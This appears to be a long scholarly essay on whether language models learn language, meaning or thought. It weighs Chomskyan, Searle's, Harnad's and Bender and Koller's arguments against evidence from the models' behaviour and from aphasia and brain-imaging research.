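Chomsky objected that a language model seems to explain neither language nor cognition if it can learn rules that no human language has. Marcus published these remarks in *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3*. Chomsky imagined a physicist whose whole theory is "Anything goes". The theory accommodates every law of nature, but also everything impossible.

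Other critics compare neural networks to epicycles. The ancient astronomer Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre of the universe and had the planets move on circles whose own centres moved on larger circles. In modern notation, a planet's position at time t is a sum with one term for each circle:

R₁(cos(ω₁t + φ₁), sin(ω₁t + φ₁)) + R₂(cos(ω₂t + φ₂), sin(ω₂t + φ₂)) + …

An astronomer can match almost any path as closely as desired by combining enough circular motions and adjusting their radii, speeds and starting angles. Matching the path of Mars this way therefore does not explain why Mars follows it. If a neural network can likewise approximate any pattern, its success in reproducing English explains nothing about English.

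The comparison is fair to the claim that a network could in principle represent any pattern, but less fair to actual networks, which learn some patterns much more easily than others. Piantadosi points out that a simple three-layer network can approximate any computable function but would do badly at predicting text. LSTMs, an older design, also did worse than transformers. What a network learns therefore depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn one generalisation rather than others that fit the same data.

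Kodner, Payne and Heinz, who defend Chomsky, make the same point for a different purpose in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained networks on a small set of examples that fitted both a hierarchical rule and a linear one. Transformers apparently inferred the hierarchical rule, and some other networks inferred the linear one. Kodner and his co-authors conclude that the networks are not blank slates, so their success cannot show that language can be learned without built-in constraints. They are right, but their point also weakens the comparison with epicycles, because a learner that favours hierarchical rules does not treat all patterns alike.

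The dispute is then about what kind of constraint a learner needs. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition have looked for hard limits that make some grammars unavailable to the learner. Machine learning theorists once similarly expected that a network flexible enough to memorise its training data would do badly on anything new. Very large networks generalise well anyway, often better than smaller ones, which Futrell and Mahowald attribute to a soft preference for simple solutions. A learner with such a preference could represent a rule that counts words and still not adopt it.

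This undermines the argument that children must have hard limits because nothing else would let them learn. Children may still have such limits, as Futrell and Mahowald accept. Kodner and colleagues add that no method can learn every computable pattern from limited data in limited time, and that children learn from several orders of magnitude less language than the models do. This is good reason to expect strong constraints in children, but it does not show whether those constraints are hard or soft, or whether they are specific to language.

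### Piantadosi's refutation and Katzir's reply

Piantadosi goes further than Futrell and Mahowald, concluding that language models refute Chomsky's whole approach. Linguists had claimed that learners needed various innate principles, including rules about what pronouns can refer to. Developers built none of these into the models, but the models still learned almost all the important phenomena of grammar.

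Piantadosi also argues that a trained model is itself a theory of language. He compares it to the work of a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance r or with its square, and who writes both possibilities into one formula:

F(r, α) = α · 1/r + (1 − α) · 1/r²

In these units, the first law predicts a force of 1/2 at r = 2 and the second predicts 1/4. If the physicist measures 1/4, the best value of α is 0, which means the second law is correct. The physicist has chosen a theory by choosing the value of a parameter. Piantadosi thinks that training a network chooses among a vast number of possible theories in the same way, by setting billions of parameters.

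One difference is that the physicist can see which law α = 0 stands for, while researchers have to work hard to find out what a network's parameters mean. Kodner and his co-authors argue that a scientific theory has to provide explanations that people can interpret. A second difference, which matters more to Chomsky's tradition, is that the physicist measures gravity to learn about gravity, while the network fits text. This gives a theory of text, and someone still has to show that it is also a theory of the people who wrote the text.

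Katzir, in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, denies that it is. He says it would be startling if a tool built for engineering turned out to explain human language, much as if a new drone happened to solve a problem about how birds fly. He gave ChatGPT two longer sentences built like these and asked which was better English:

- The man that Mary met and that John wrote about has left.
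- The man that Mary met and that John wrote about his plans has left.

ChatGPT chose the sentence built like the second one, which is ungrammatical. "The man" is understood as the object of "met" in the first half of the description, so it must have a place in the second half too. In the first sentence that place is after "about", but in the second sentence "his plans" fills it. Katzir says that every English-speaking child knows this, and that four other models he and his colleagues had tested also failed.

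Such failures are weak evidence about what models can learn, because later models may well avoid them. But Katzir's argument doesn't require the failures to persist. He says a larger model's success would change nothing if the model needed far more text than a child hears.

Katzir's argument from what languages have in common is more durable. He invents the word "gleeb", and stipulates that "Gleeb boys smoke" is true when there are more boys than smokers. If there are five boys, and two of them are the only smokers, the sentence is true. If three girls then take up smoking, it becomes false, although nothing about the boys has changed. Words like "every", "some" and "most" never work this way. To find out whether most boys smoke, you only need to check the boys. The verb "outnumber" expresses the same meaning as "gleeb", so the meaning itself is not especially strange, but no known language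 seems to have such a word in the position of "every". He sees nothing in language models that would lead to this pattern.

Piantadosi doubts that linguists have found any true universals, and he would explain common patterns by the needs of communication, the limits of memory and the way languages pass from one generation to the next. He also complains that Chomsky's own explanations are incomplete, because Chomsky says that people have Merge because it is the simplest possible operation but gives no independent reason to consider it simpler than the alternatives. Katzir replies that the survey Piantadosi relies on against universals doesn't discuss the ones Katzir lists, and that none of Piantadosi's other sources derives them.

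Katzir has the stronger argument about explanation. A model's perfect use of "every" does not explain why "gleeb" is missing from the world's languages. But that is not evidence that the model lacks the grammar of "every", and the absence of "gleeb" supports an innate faculty only if a theory of that faculty predicts it. The models do refute the claim that no system could learn so much grammar without grammatical principles built in. They leave open whether children, who hear far less language, have such principles. Chesi (2025), who works within Chomsky's current framework, also denies that the models refute that framework, though he wants his field to adopt computational and experimental methods.

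### The String Statistics Strawman

Futrell and Mahowald think that many objections to language models come from one bad argument, which they call the String Statistics Strawman. In outline, it runs:

1. Language is a formal system that generates sentences from structured representations.
2. Language models, like the simple word-counting models of the 1950s, are statistical and learn from strings of words.
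3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that the surface statistics of strings cannot characterise such a system.
4. Therefore, language models do not model language in this sense.

Futrell and Mahowald accept that the first three steps could be true, but reject the inference to step 4. Step 2 describes what a model learns from and what kind of output it gives. Step 3 is about models that represent only surface statistics. The conclusion follows only if a system that learns from strings can represent nothing beyond those statistics.

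A probabilistic grammar shows why being statistical does not rule out structure. Take three rules for building noun phrases, where the numbers are the probabilities of choosing each rule:

- noun phrase → "the" + noun (0.8)
- noun phrase → noun phrase + prepositional phrase (0.2)
- prepositional phrase → preposition + noun phrase (1)

To build "the keys to the cabinet", the grammar applies the second rule once, the third rule once and the first rule twice. Ignoring the choice of particular words, the probability is 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128. The second rule can apply to its own output, so phrases can nest without limit. The grammar assigns probabilities to strings, and it is also recursive and hierarchical.

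Bolhuis and his co-authors contrast the probabilistic nature of language models with the recursive function they attribute to the mind, and say that an LLM "in its current probabilistic form" can never be the real thing. The example shows that this contrast is mistaken, but their other arguments do not depend on it. They also say that children learn from little input and pass through stages unlike anything in a model's training, and that models fail to distinguish possible from impossible languages. Experiments can test these claims because they are about how particular systems behave.

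Even if a model can learn the structure of language, existing models may not have done so. Futrell and Mahowald believe that the leading models have, citing grammatical tests and experiments on the models' internal activity. They grant that the structures a model builds can be wrong and do not always generalise as a person's would.

The distinction between a system and its products also holds. Two grammars can produce the same strings from different structures. One might build "the keys to the cabinet" out of "the keys" and "to the cabinet", while another might add one word at a time from the left and never treat "the cabinet" as a unit. So matching what people write doesn't show that a model has the system people have. If researchers found that a model had arrived at the structures linguists propose, Futrell and Mahowald would count that as a striking victory for Chomsky's tradition. The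 victory would be awkward, because it would confirm the tradition's theory of structure but refute its claim that models lack such structures.

Even if no model has the human system, it does not follow that models understand nothing. Resnik's aliens would presumably understand English without a human language faculty. The conclusion that models lack understanding requires the further claim that only structures built by the faculty can determine meaning. The sentences about the boy and his essay support part of that claim, because a reader who tracked only word order would misunderstand some of them. But they do not show that only the human faculty could supply the structure.

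## The view that models produce form without meaning

Someone can accept that a language model has learned English grammar perfectly and still deny that it understands any English. Critics who take this view reject step 2 of the argument from structure. They think meaning is essential to language, and that form alone (the marks or sounds and the patterns they make) does not provide it.

Even a perfect score on tests of verb agreement or nested clauses cannot refute the view, because its proponents already grant that machines can produce grammatical text. The dispute is about what meaning requires. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* opens by calling it unquestionable that the models produce grammatical, fluent and informative text. The older arguments, from 1980 and 1990, start from a machine whose replies nobody could tell from a native speaker's.

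### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though this wasn't in the story, because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers said such a program literally understood the story.

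Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines doing a program's work himself. He is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can identify the symbols only by their shapes, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others. The people outside call one batch "a story," another "questions," and the symbols he hands back "answers," though he does not know this. He also answers questions about stories in English, which he does understand. Eventually his Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's, and from outside they look as good as his English ones.

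His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A computer program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape.
2. A person could follow any such program for Chinese without understanding Chinese.
3. If running the program were enough for understanding, that person would understand Chinese.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding, in a person or in a computer.

This conclusion applies to programs, not to machines in general. Searle thought machines can obviously think, because brains are machines. He also allowed that people might build a thinking machine if they could duplicate the brain's causal powers, though he left it to science to discover what those powers are.

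Schank's programmers wrote their rules by hand, whereas a neural network learns from examples. Searle's argument still applies, because the man could calculate the network's probabilities on paper. He would look up a list of numbers for each symbol, do the arithmetic, and use the result to choose the next symbol. *Nonzero* objects that a language model contains a map on which a word's position reflects its meaning, while Searle's rule book only converts one string of symbols into another. But the rule book could include the map as columns of numbers, and the man would still not know what any symbol meant. The objection therefore succeeds only if something other than the man can understand the symbols.

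Defenders of the systems reply to Searle's Chinese room argument say that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the notes and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by having the man memorise everything and do the calculations in his head. The man now contains the whole system and still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either. Some defenders respond that the man would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He says that his opponents credit the Chinese subsystem with more only because it gives the right answers, and that whether right answers are enough is the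 point in dispute.

Searle's own answer has a similar gap, because a person can contain a system that does things she can't do herself. Her immune system, for example, distinguishes between viruses that she has never heard of. The example shows that the man's ignorance of Chinese can't settle whether the program he has memorised understands it, though it doesn't show that the program does. Step 3 is the weakest premise, because it assumes that any understanding would have to belong to the man. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) draws the more modest lesson that Searle has set the task of explaining how a system can understand Chinese when its central symbol manipulator does not.

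It is also hard to know how far to trust intuitions about the version in which the man memorises the rules. Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token, or about 810 billion steps. At one step per second, the man would need more than 25,000 years for each token. Searle's argument doesn't depend on speed, but nobody has a reliable sense of whether such a process would amount to understanding.

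Supporters of the robot reply would put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to things. Searle first points out that they are conceding that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know either of these things. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) repeats the phrase "just more Chinese" to describe what the camera supplies.

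If this answer works, it also works against current models that accept pictures, because they turn pictures into numbers just as they do sentences. But it relies on the same inference as before, that the whole robot doesn't know something because the man doesn't know it. Anyone who rejects that inference in the first case has no reason to accept it here.

Searle also considers the reply that people judge each other by behaviour and should judge computers the same way, which is close to Turing's argument from consistency. He answers that the question is what people attribute to others when they say that others understand, not how they know it. He agrees that anyone would credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person and they knew nothing more about it, but he thinks they would withdraw that judgement on learning that a formal program produced the behaviour. Turing's argument alone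 does not rebut this, because it gives no reason to ignore what people later learn about the mechanism. But learning that a program produced the behaviour counts against understanding only if programs can't produce understanding, so Searle's answer depends on the room argument and can't strengthen it.

### The dictionary

Searle's example relies on an intuition about a person, while Harnad's, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), relies more on the symbols themselves. Suppose you had to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each word you look up leads only to more Chinese words, and you never learn what any of them means. Harnad thinks this would be difficult for someone learning a second language. Codebreakers, who already knew a language and a good deal about the world, have done something similar. He thinks it would be impossible for someone learning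 a first language, even with access to the whole of Chinese literature, a situation much like a language model's pretraining.

His first premise is that a symbol's shape is arbitrary, so a word's shape doesn't show what the word refers to. His second is that linking a symbol to other arbitrary symbols cannot connect it to what it refers to. He concludes that a system made only of such links has meaning for the people who interpret it, as a book does, but none of its own. The symbol grounding problem is the problem of how a system's symbols could have meanings that don't depend on an interpreter.

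Unlike Searle, Harnad proposed a solution that a computer scientist could try to build. A system would first learn to recognise some kinds of things, such as horses and stripes, through its senses and attach names to them. It could then learn other words from descriptions. If told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) asks how many words a learner must know by some other means before definitions can supply the rest. A toy dictionary shows how this works:

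- zebra: a horse with stripes
- stripe: a line
- line: a stripe
- horse: an animal like a mare
- mare: a female horse

A search that starts from "zebra" ends in one of two loops, either between "stripe" and "line" or between "horse" and "mare". Someone who can already recognise lines and mares can work out "stripe" and "horse", and from those "zebra". They would also need "animal", "female" and the small words, which this dictionary leaves out. In general, the learner must already know at least one word in every loop. So even if Harnad is right, a system would not need separate experience of everything it can talk about.

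Harnad's second premise is the weaker one. Although a single symbol's shape is arbitrary, the pattern of links among thousands of symbols depends partly on the world that people write about. "Horse" occurs with "saddle" because people put saddles on horses. Codebreakers combine such patterns with other knowledge, but a learner with vastly more text might not need that other knowledge. Piantadosi and Hill's theory of conceptual roles goes further by treating such relations as a large part of meaning.

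Harnad's argument also doesn't fit language models neatly. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle attacked both neural networks and programs with explicit symbols, while Harnad attacked only the latter. Harnad denied that networks were symbol systems and proposed using them to connect names to sensory input. A model trained only on text is a network without sensory input, so his worry about learning from Chinese literature still applies to it. The worry applies less clearly to a model that has also learned from pictures, since the pictures might supply some of the known words that the dictionary learner lacked.

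### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* ("natural language understanding"), adapted these worries to systems trained to predict text. In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and message each other through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

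The octopus handles small talk well because B's replies to it followed patterns. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it can send the sort of praise that B used to send. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks for help fending it off with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered bears or sticks and can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller say that its earlier replies seemed to make sense only because A attributed meaning to them.

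The argument behind the story starts from a definition. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to convey or achieve. If E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents, then

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), each matching an expression e with a speaker's intent i. For example, "It's cold in here" might be paired with the wish that someone would close the window. Understanding a speaker means working out i from e, and the intents are usually about things outside language. A system trained only to predict strings of text is given the expressions but not the intents, so they conclude that it cannot, even in principle, learn the relation between the two.

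That conclusion also assumes that nobody can learn a set of pairs by seeing only one member of each. Critics reply that the expressions carry information about the intents, so the octopus could learn more than the story supposes. If B often answers A's reports of rain with advice to cover the firewood, and never with advice to lie on the beach, the octopus learns something about how rain, fires and beaches are related. With enough messages, it might build a rich account of life on the islands.

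Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text doesn't matter, because the octopus would still have only form, and A could always meet a new situation that the earlier messages had not prepared the octopus for. This answer is convincing if the octopus only matches new messages to old replies, but less so if it has learned how things on the islands are related, because it could then combine what it has learned in new ways. People do this when they give sensible advice about animals they have only read about, though they have at least seen other animals.

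The story also leads to a prediction about behaviour, which has not held up well. When Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, its replies were unhelpful, but current models answer such questions sensibly. They have an advantage over the octopus because they were trained on a great deal of text about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages. Still, their answers show that a system can give helpful advice about bears without ever having encountered one.

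A defender can say that the models still don't understand the advice they give, because by Bender and Koller's definition a system that learned only from text has no access to meaning, however well it answers. But by that reasoning the octopus would have lacked understanding even if it had saved A's life, so its failure to help A against the bear can't be what shows that it lacks understanding. The conclusion has to rest on the definition and the premise about pairs alone.

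The conclusion applies only to systems trained solely to predict strings. Bender and Koller allow that a system with other kinds of data could learn meaning to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. Many current systems have also learned from pictures, people's ratings and the results of running programs. The octopus story doesn't address whether those sources provide enough information about what speakers intend.

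### What "stochastic parrot" means

The best-known label for this view, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper discusses the risks of ever larger language models, including their environmental and financial costs, prejudice in their training text, and the ease with which fluent text can mislead people. It defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities (hence "stochastic") but "without any reference to meaning".

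The definition of a stochastic parrot combines two claims. The first is that a model produces text by joining up sequences it has seen, which experiments on memorisation can test. The second is that it does so without meaning, which is close to Bender and Koller's conclusion. Evidence that models do much more than recombine old sequences would refute the first claim but not necessarily the second. People who argue about whether models are stochastic parrots often have different claims in mind.

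The 2021 paper also says that no intention to communicate lies behind a model's text, and that the text does not draw on any representation of the world or of what the reader is thinking. Its stated reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio (2026), an artist and writer sympathetic to the paper, sees an easy rebuttal, since much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with listeners. He replies that the data preserve the form of sharing but not the intent. He has the most trouble with the claim about the reader, because developers use people's ratings to adjust models to an imagined reader.

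Salvaggio is less troubled by the claim about the world. A model with access to live data can check whether a train has left the station, but he says this changes little about meaning, because the model receives the train's status as more text. Searle answered the robot reply in much the same way. The argument has some force, but a person who checks a departures board also learns about the train from text. The difference must lie in what the person already knows about trains, so Salvaggio needs a separate argument that the model knows nothing comparable.

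Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna restate the view in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, where they call language models "synthetic text extruding machines". They liken the process to extruding plastic, with text forced through machinery to produce something that looks like communication but has no intent or thinking mind behind it. The new image puts less emphasis on stitching together old sequences and more on the absence of intent. In a set of slides, Bender (2025) follows the retort "But how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" with definitions of dehumanisation. She evidently worries that people who defend the machines in this way end up with a diminished view of human beings.

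Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, titled her March 2026 post "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot". Her title is consistent with the paper's definition, which covered only language models. AI also includes many systems that are not language models, as well as products that combine a language model with search engines and other programs. Applying the label to all of AI claims more than the paper did.

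### The argument from intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that words have no literal meaning when a language model produces them. This is a stronger claim than that models fail to understand their words. Their first premise is that words have literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions. Their second is that language models cannot have intentions of the right kind.

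Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example. Suppose that Sita sees a sports bat in the window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and thinks she means the sports bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she has said something false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" means here, even though her listeners interpret it differently.

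They then extend the point to all words. Any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and something has to determine which one a speaker is using. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in Britain and about footwear in Canada. Convention limits what a speaker can mean, but they argue that her intentions determine which conventions apply. Her intentions need not be conscious. She only needs a concept of the animal that corresponds to one meaning of "bat" and explains why she says the word.

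This account also explains why chatbots seem to make sense. If an ant left a trail in the sand that happened to look like the sentence about the bat, people would read it as English even though the ant had asserted nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning, and accept that people can gain knowledge by attributing it to a model's text. When a model answers that a bat is a mammal that can fly, readers naturally take "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and true. On this view, there is no fact about which kind of bat the model meant.

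The second premise is the weaker of the two. One reason Hattiangadi and Schoubye give for it is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. This is true only of the model's first step, because attention then changes the vector to fit the context. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the example of "play", which has one representation in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play". A model can therefore have different internal states for the two kinds of bat, and these can affect what it writes next. Such states meet at least part of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of an unconscious intention.

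They also say that one could interpret any set of vectors in many ways, and that the same type of network can process proteins or brain scans. But one could also interpret the activity of Sita's neurons in many ways, and they don't conclude that she means nothing. The test on their account is whether her concepts track what words contribute to the truth of sentences. The range of other data that a network's design could handle doesn't show whether a particular trained model's internal states do this.

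Another reply targets the first premise. People often use words successfully by deferring to others. Suppose that Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano, reads on a website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which was in fact proved by Gödel. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing true about him. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argue that she can refer to him because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. A language model gets its words from such a community too, so its words could refer in the same way.

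Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word's reference requires an intention to use the word as others do. They cite an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, and so is no longer using it for the emperor. But the example shows only that a contrary intention can break the link to the original reference, not that the link needs a positive intention when nobody is trying to break it. Mandelkern and Linzen add that if borrowing reference does require an intention, it must be a very slight one, and they see no clear argument that a model couldn't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that a general intention to speak as others do would not settle which sense of "bat" a speaker means. That is a good reply for ambiguous words, but it largely doesn't apply to names like "Peano", so it doesn't show that everything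 a model writes is meaningless.

In a related reply, Lederman and Mahowald compared a model to a photocopier to support their earlier view that a model's words inherit their meaning from human writers. A copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a copier preserves the original text, whereas a model responds only to statistics. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If English* texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would learn the same parameters and produce the same output as one trained on English.

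Changing what words mean would ordinarily change what people write, and so would change the model, but this test assumes that the statistics would stay the same. People write that they opened an umbrella because it was raining, and they would not write this if "umbrella" meant a shoe. The test does show that meanings can affect a text-trained model only through the text. But Lucy's information about Peano also reached her only through text, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that she can talk about him. They would say that Lucy, unlike the model, formed a concept of Peano when she read the page.

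## The view that language can be had without thought or a mind

Some researchers now accept that language models have learned a language, or most of one, but deny that anything with language must also be able to think. It was natural to treat fluent language as a sign of thought because, until recently, only people wrote fluent paragraphs, and those people could also think.

Cognitive scientists such as Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and Evelina Fedorenko base this view on studies of the brain. They hold that language is a mental capacity distinct from thinking. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby bases it on theories of signs, and holds that language is a public system that a machine can capture without having a mind. Weatherby and the cognitive scientists would respond differently to step 3 of the argument from structure, that language is part of the mind. The cognitive scientists accept that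 language is a capacity in people's heads but deny that it is the medium of thought. Weatherby places language in culture rather than in individual heads.

### Formal and functional competence

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Mahowald, Blank and colleagues divide mastery of a language into two abilities. One is formal competence, which means getting the form right. English speakers know, for example, that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, and that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine.

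Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. Someone who says "You're 15, you can't go to a bar" has to know a rule and apply it to a particular person. Someone who asks for a ride has a goal and some idea of how the listener might react. Mahowald and colleagues concentrate on four abilities that such uses require: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as a story unfolds, and social reasoning. None is specific to language. People also use social reasoning to follow a silent film, for example.

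Handling meaning is partly a matter of formal competence and partly of functional competence. Working out from the words and their order who did the chasing in "The cat chased the dog" is a formal ability, while knowing that dogs chase cats more often is functional. A model can be better at one than the other. Some earlier models recognised the construction in "The better the syntax, the better the semantics" but had trouble inferring from it that if the syntax has improved, the semantics has too.

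Mahowald and colleagues use the distinction to identify two fallacies, that whatever is good at language must also be good at thought, and that whatever is bad at thought must also be bad at language. These are logically the same claim, because "if A then B" is equivalent to "if not B then not A". So someone who concludes that a chatbot is intelligent because it writes fluently relies on the same assumption as someone who concludes that it doesn't really know English because it is bad at arithmetic.

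It doesn't follow that fluent language is no evidence of thought. The strength of the evidence depends on a ratio:

P(fluent text | the writer can think) / P(fluent text | the writer cannot think)

When people were the only writers, fluent text was very strong evidence of thought because it was almost never produced without it. If training on text can produce fluent writing without thought, a machine's fluency may be almost no evidence that it thinks. How much fluent text shows about a machine therefore depends on whether language and thought can occur separately, and most of the evidence on that question comes from people.

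### People who lose language and can still think

Aphasia is a loss of language that usually follows a stroke or a degenerative disease. People with global aphasia, the most severe form, can produce and understand at most a small set of words. Yet Mahowald and colleagues report that some people with severe aphasia can play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect, and manage complicated social situations.

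Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review many such cases. People who had lost much of their vocabulary and grammar could still make plans, follow non-verbal instructions and reason logically and scientifically. They could also work out what other people believed. In a typical test of this, one character moves an object while another is away, and the person being tested has to say where the absent character will think it is. Answering correctly requires keeping the character's false belief separate from the facts.

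The researchers checked that these patients had lost words and grammar, not just their hearing or control of their mouths. This matters because someone who merely cannot speak might still be thinking in sentences.

Many other patients lose some of their reasoning along with their language. Fedorenko and colleagues explain this by the closeness of the brain areas involved, since a stroke can easily damage neighbouring areas. Even a few clear cases of people doing a kind of thinking without language are enough to show that it does not require language. These cases show less about how well the patients reason, because a person can pass a test of logic and still find some kinds of thinking harder than before.

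### What the language areas do during other tasks

Brain scans provide evidence from healthy people. Functional MRI, or fMRI, tracks changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. Researchers can find a person's language areas by comparing activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read made-up words such as "blunker" and "stowlaf". These areas respond most strongly to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words, and least to made-up words, which suggests that they process both word meanings and sentence structure. They respond to speech, writing and sign language alike.

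The researchers then have people do other tasks and see whether the same areas respond. Fedorenko and colleagues report a clear division between these areas and two other networks:

| Network | Responds to | Shows little or no response to |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Understanding and producing sentences | Arithmetic, logic, computer code, working-memory tasks, thinking about other minds |
| Multiple demand | New problems, mathematics, logic, computer code | Language as such, social reasoning |
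| Theory of mind | Thinking about beliefs and other mental states | Language as such, demanding problem-solving tasks |

Studies of patients and brain scans of healthy volunteers each make up for a weakness in the other. A patient's brain may have reorganised after the damage, so that another area took over a task that once depended on language. Such reorganisation cannot explain the results from healthy volunteers. But a scan alone cannot show whether a weak response in the language areas matters for the task. The patients show that people can do the tasks even after severe damage to their language.

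The separation between language and thought in the brain is not absolute. Pictures and silent films produce some response in the language areas, though much less than words do. Some neuroscientists doubt that there is a dedicated language network at all. They suspect that averaging scans across people and subtracting the activity in one task from that in another make language look more localised than it is. Even if they are right about the scans, they would still have to explain how some patients can reason without language.

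### People who keep language and reason badly

A fluent model that could not think would be a case of language without thought, the reverse of aphasia. Fedorenko and colleagues give several human examples. People with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome have varying degrees of intellectual disability, but their vocabulary and grammar appear close to typical. Schizophrenia and some brain injuries can affect reasoning while sparing language. Mahowald and colleagues add semantic dementia, in which people can still speak but lose knowledge of the world, such as that pumpkins are usually orange, and have trouble even when researchers test them with pictures.

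These examples show that good language does not guarantee good reasoning, but they are less extreme than global aphasia, which removes nearly all of a person's language. People with Williams syndrome still remember, want things and draw conclusions. The evidence from people makes it easier to believe that a system could have language and no mind, but neither paper describes anyone who kept their language and lost nearly all thought.

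### Whether thought can develop without language

Adults with aphasia had language while they were learning to reason, so language might still be necessary for learning to think, even if adults can think without it.

There is some evidence that language helps people think. Mahowald and colleagues note that babies learn new categories more easily when each comes with a name, and that children who gain access to language late also develop social reasoning late. In another kind of experiment, calling the bigger of two objects "daddy" and the smaller one "baby" helped children solve problems about relative size.

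The best evidence that language is not strictly necessary for thought comes from deaf children whose hearing parents don't know sign language. Some of them go years with little or no exposure to language. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that this harms them and delays some kinds of reasoning, but they can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and causes, and build rich knowledge of the world. Babies who cannot yet talk and animals such as crows and octopuses also solve difficult problems.

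Fedorenko and colleagues also point out that by about age four, children's language areas are already separate from those for reasoning. But most children have been talking for a couple of years by then. The researchers acknowledge that little is known about how the brain changes between six months and three years, when children start to connect words with meanings, because children of that age are hard to scan. The separation at four is therefore weak evidence about how reasoning first develops. It seems unlikely that complex thought requires language, but quite likely that language helps some kinds of thought develop.

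This matters for models because language might also help a machine learn to reason. Mahowald and colleagues say that a model trained only on text could in principle acquire much of functional competence, because text contains so much information about the world.

### A Chomskyan reply

In Chomsky's tradition, the language faculty itself generates structures of thought, as Bolhuis and colleagues put it. Watumull's *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* (2024) defends a version of this view against Fedorenko and colleagues. He thinks people use language mainly to create thoughts and only sometimes to communicate them.

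Watumull complains that Fedorenko and colleagues never define "language" or "thought". The complaint is not quite fair, because they describe thought as knowledge of the world and reasoning with that knowledge, and language as what lets people produce and interpret meaningful sequences of words.

His main objection is that the studies test performance, not competence. He compares aphasia with an inability to read. Some people have normal language but can't read, and nobody concludes from this that evolution gave humans a separate reading faculty. They have lost, or never gained, one way of using what they know. Similarly, a patient with aphasia might have lost the ability to use language in conversation while keeping an underlying knowledge of language that structures their thoughts.

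The objection identifies a real gap. But people who cannot read can still speak and understand speech, whereas global aphasia affects speaking, listening, reading and writing, so the hidden competence would have to survive the loss of nearly all its observable uses. It would also have to operate during logic and arithmetic without much activity in the brain areas that respond to sentence structure. That is possible, but Watumull does not say what observation would count against it. He says that no psychological or neurobiological experiment can falsify what we learn by introspection about creating thoughts by putting them into words. If he is right, the studies he criticises cannot refute his view, but no experiment can support it over their conclusions either.

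Part of the dispute is about the word "language". Watumull uses it for a general ability to build structures from words, musical notes or numbers. On that definition, a patient with aphasia who does algebra is using language, so the evidence from aphasia is irrelevant. But this ability is not the same thing as English, and mastery of English would be evidence of it only if nothing else could produce the same sentences.

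Watumull is more persuasive about inner speech. Fedorenko and colleagues say that only some people report an inner voice, and conclude that thinking does not require one. Watumull replies that people can fail to notice what goes on in their own minds. He is right, so the case against thinking in language should rest on brain scans and studies of patients rather than on what people report about their experience.

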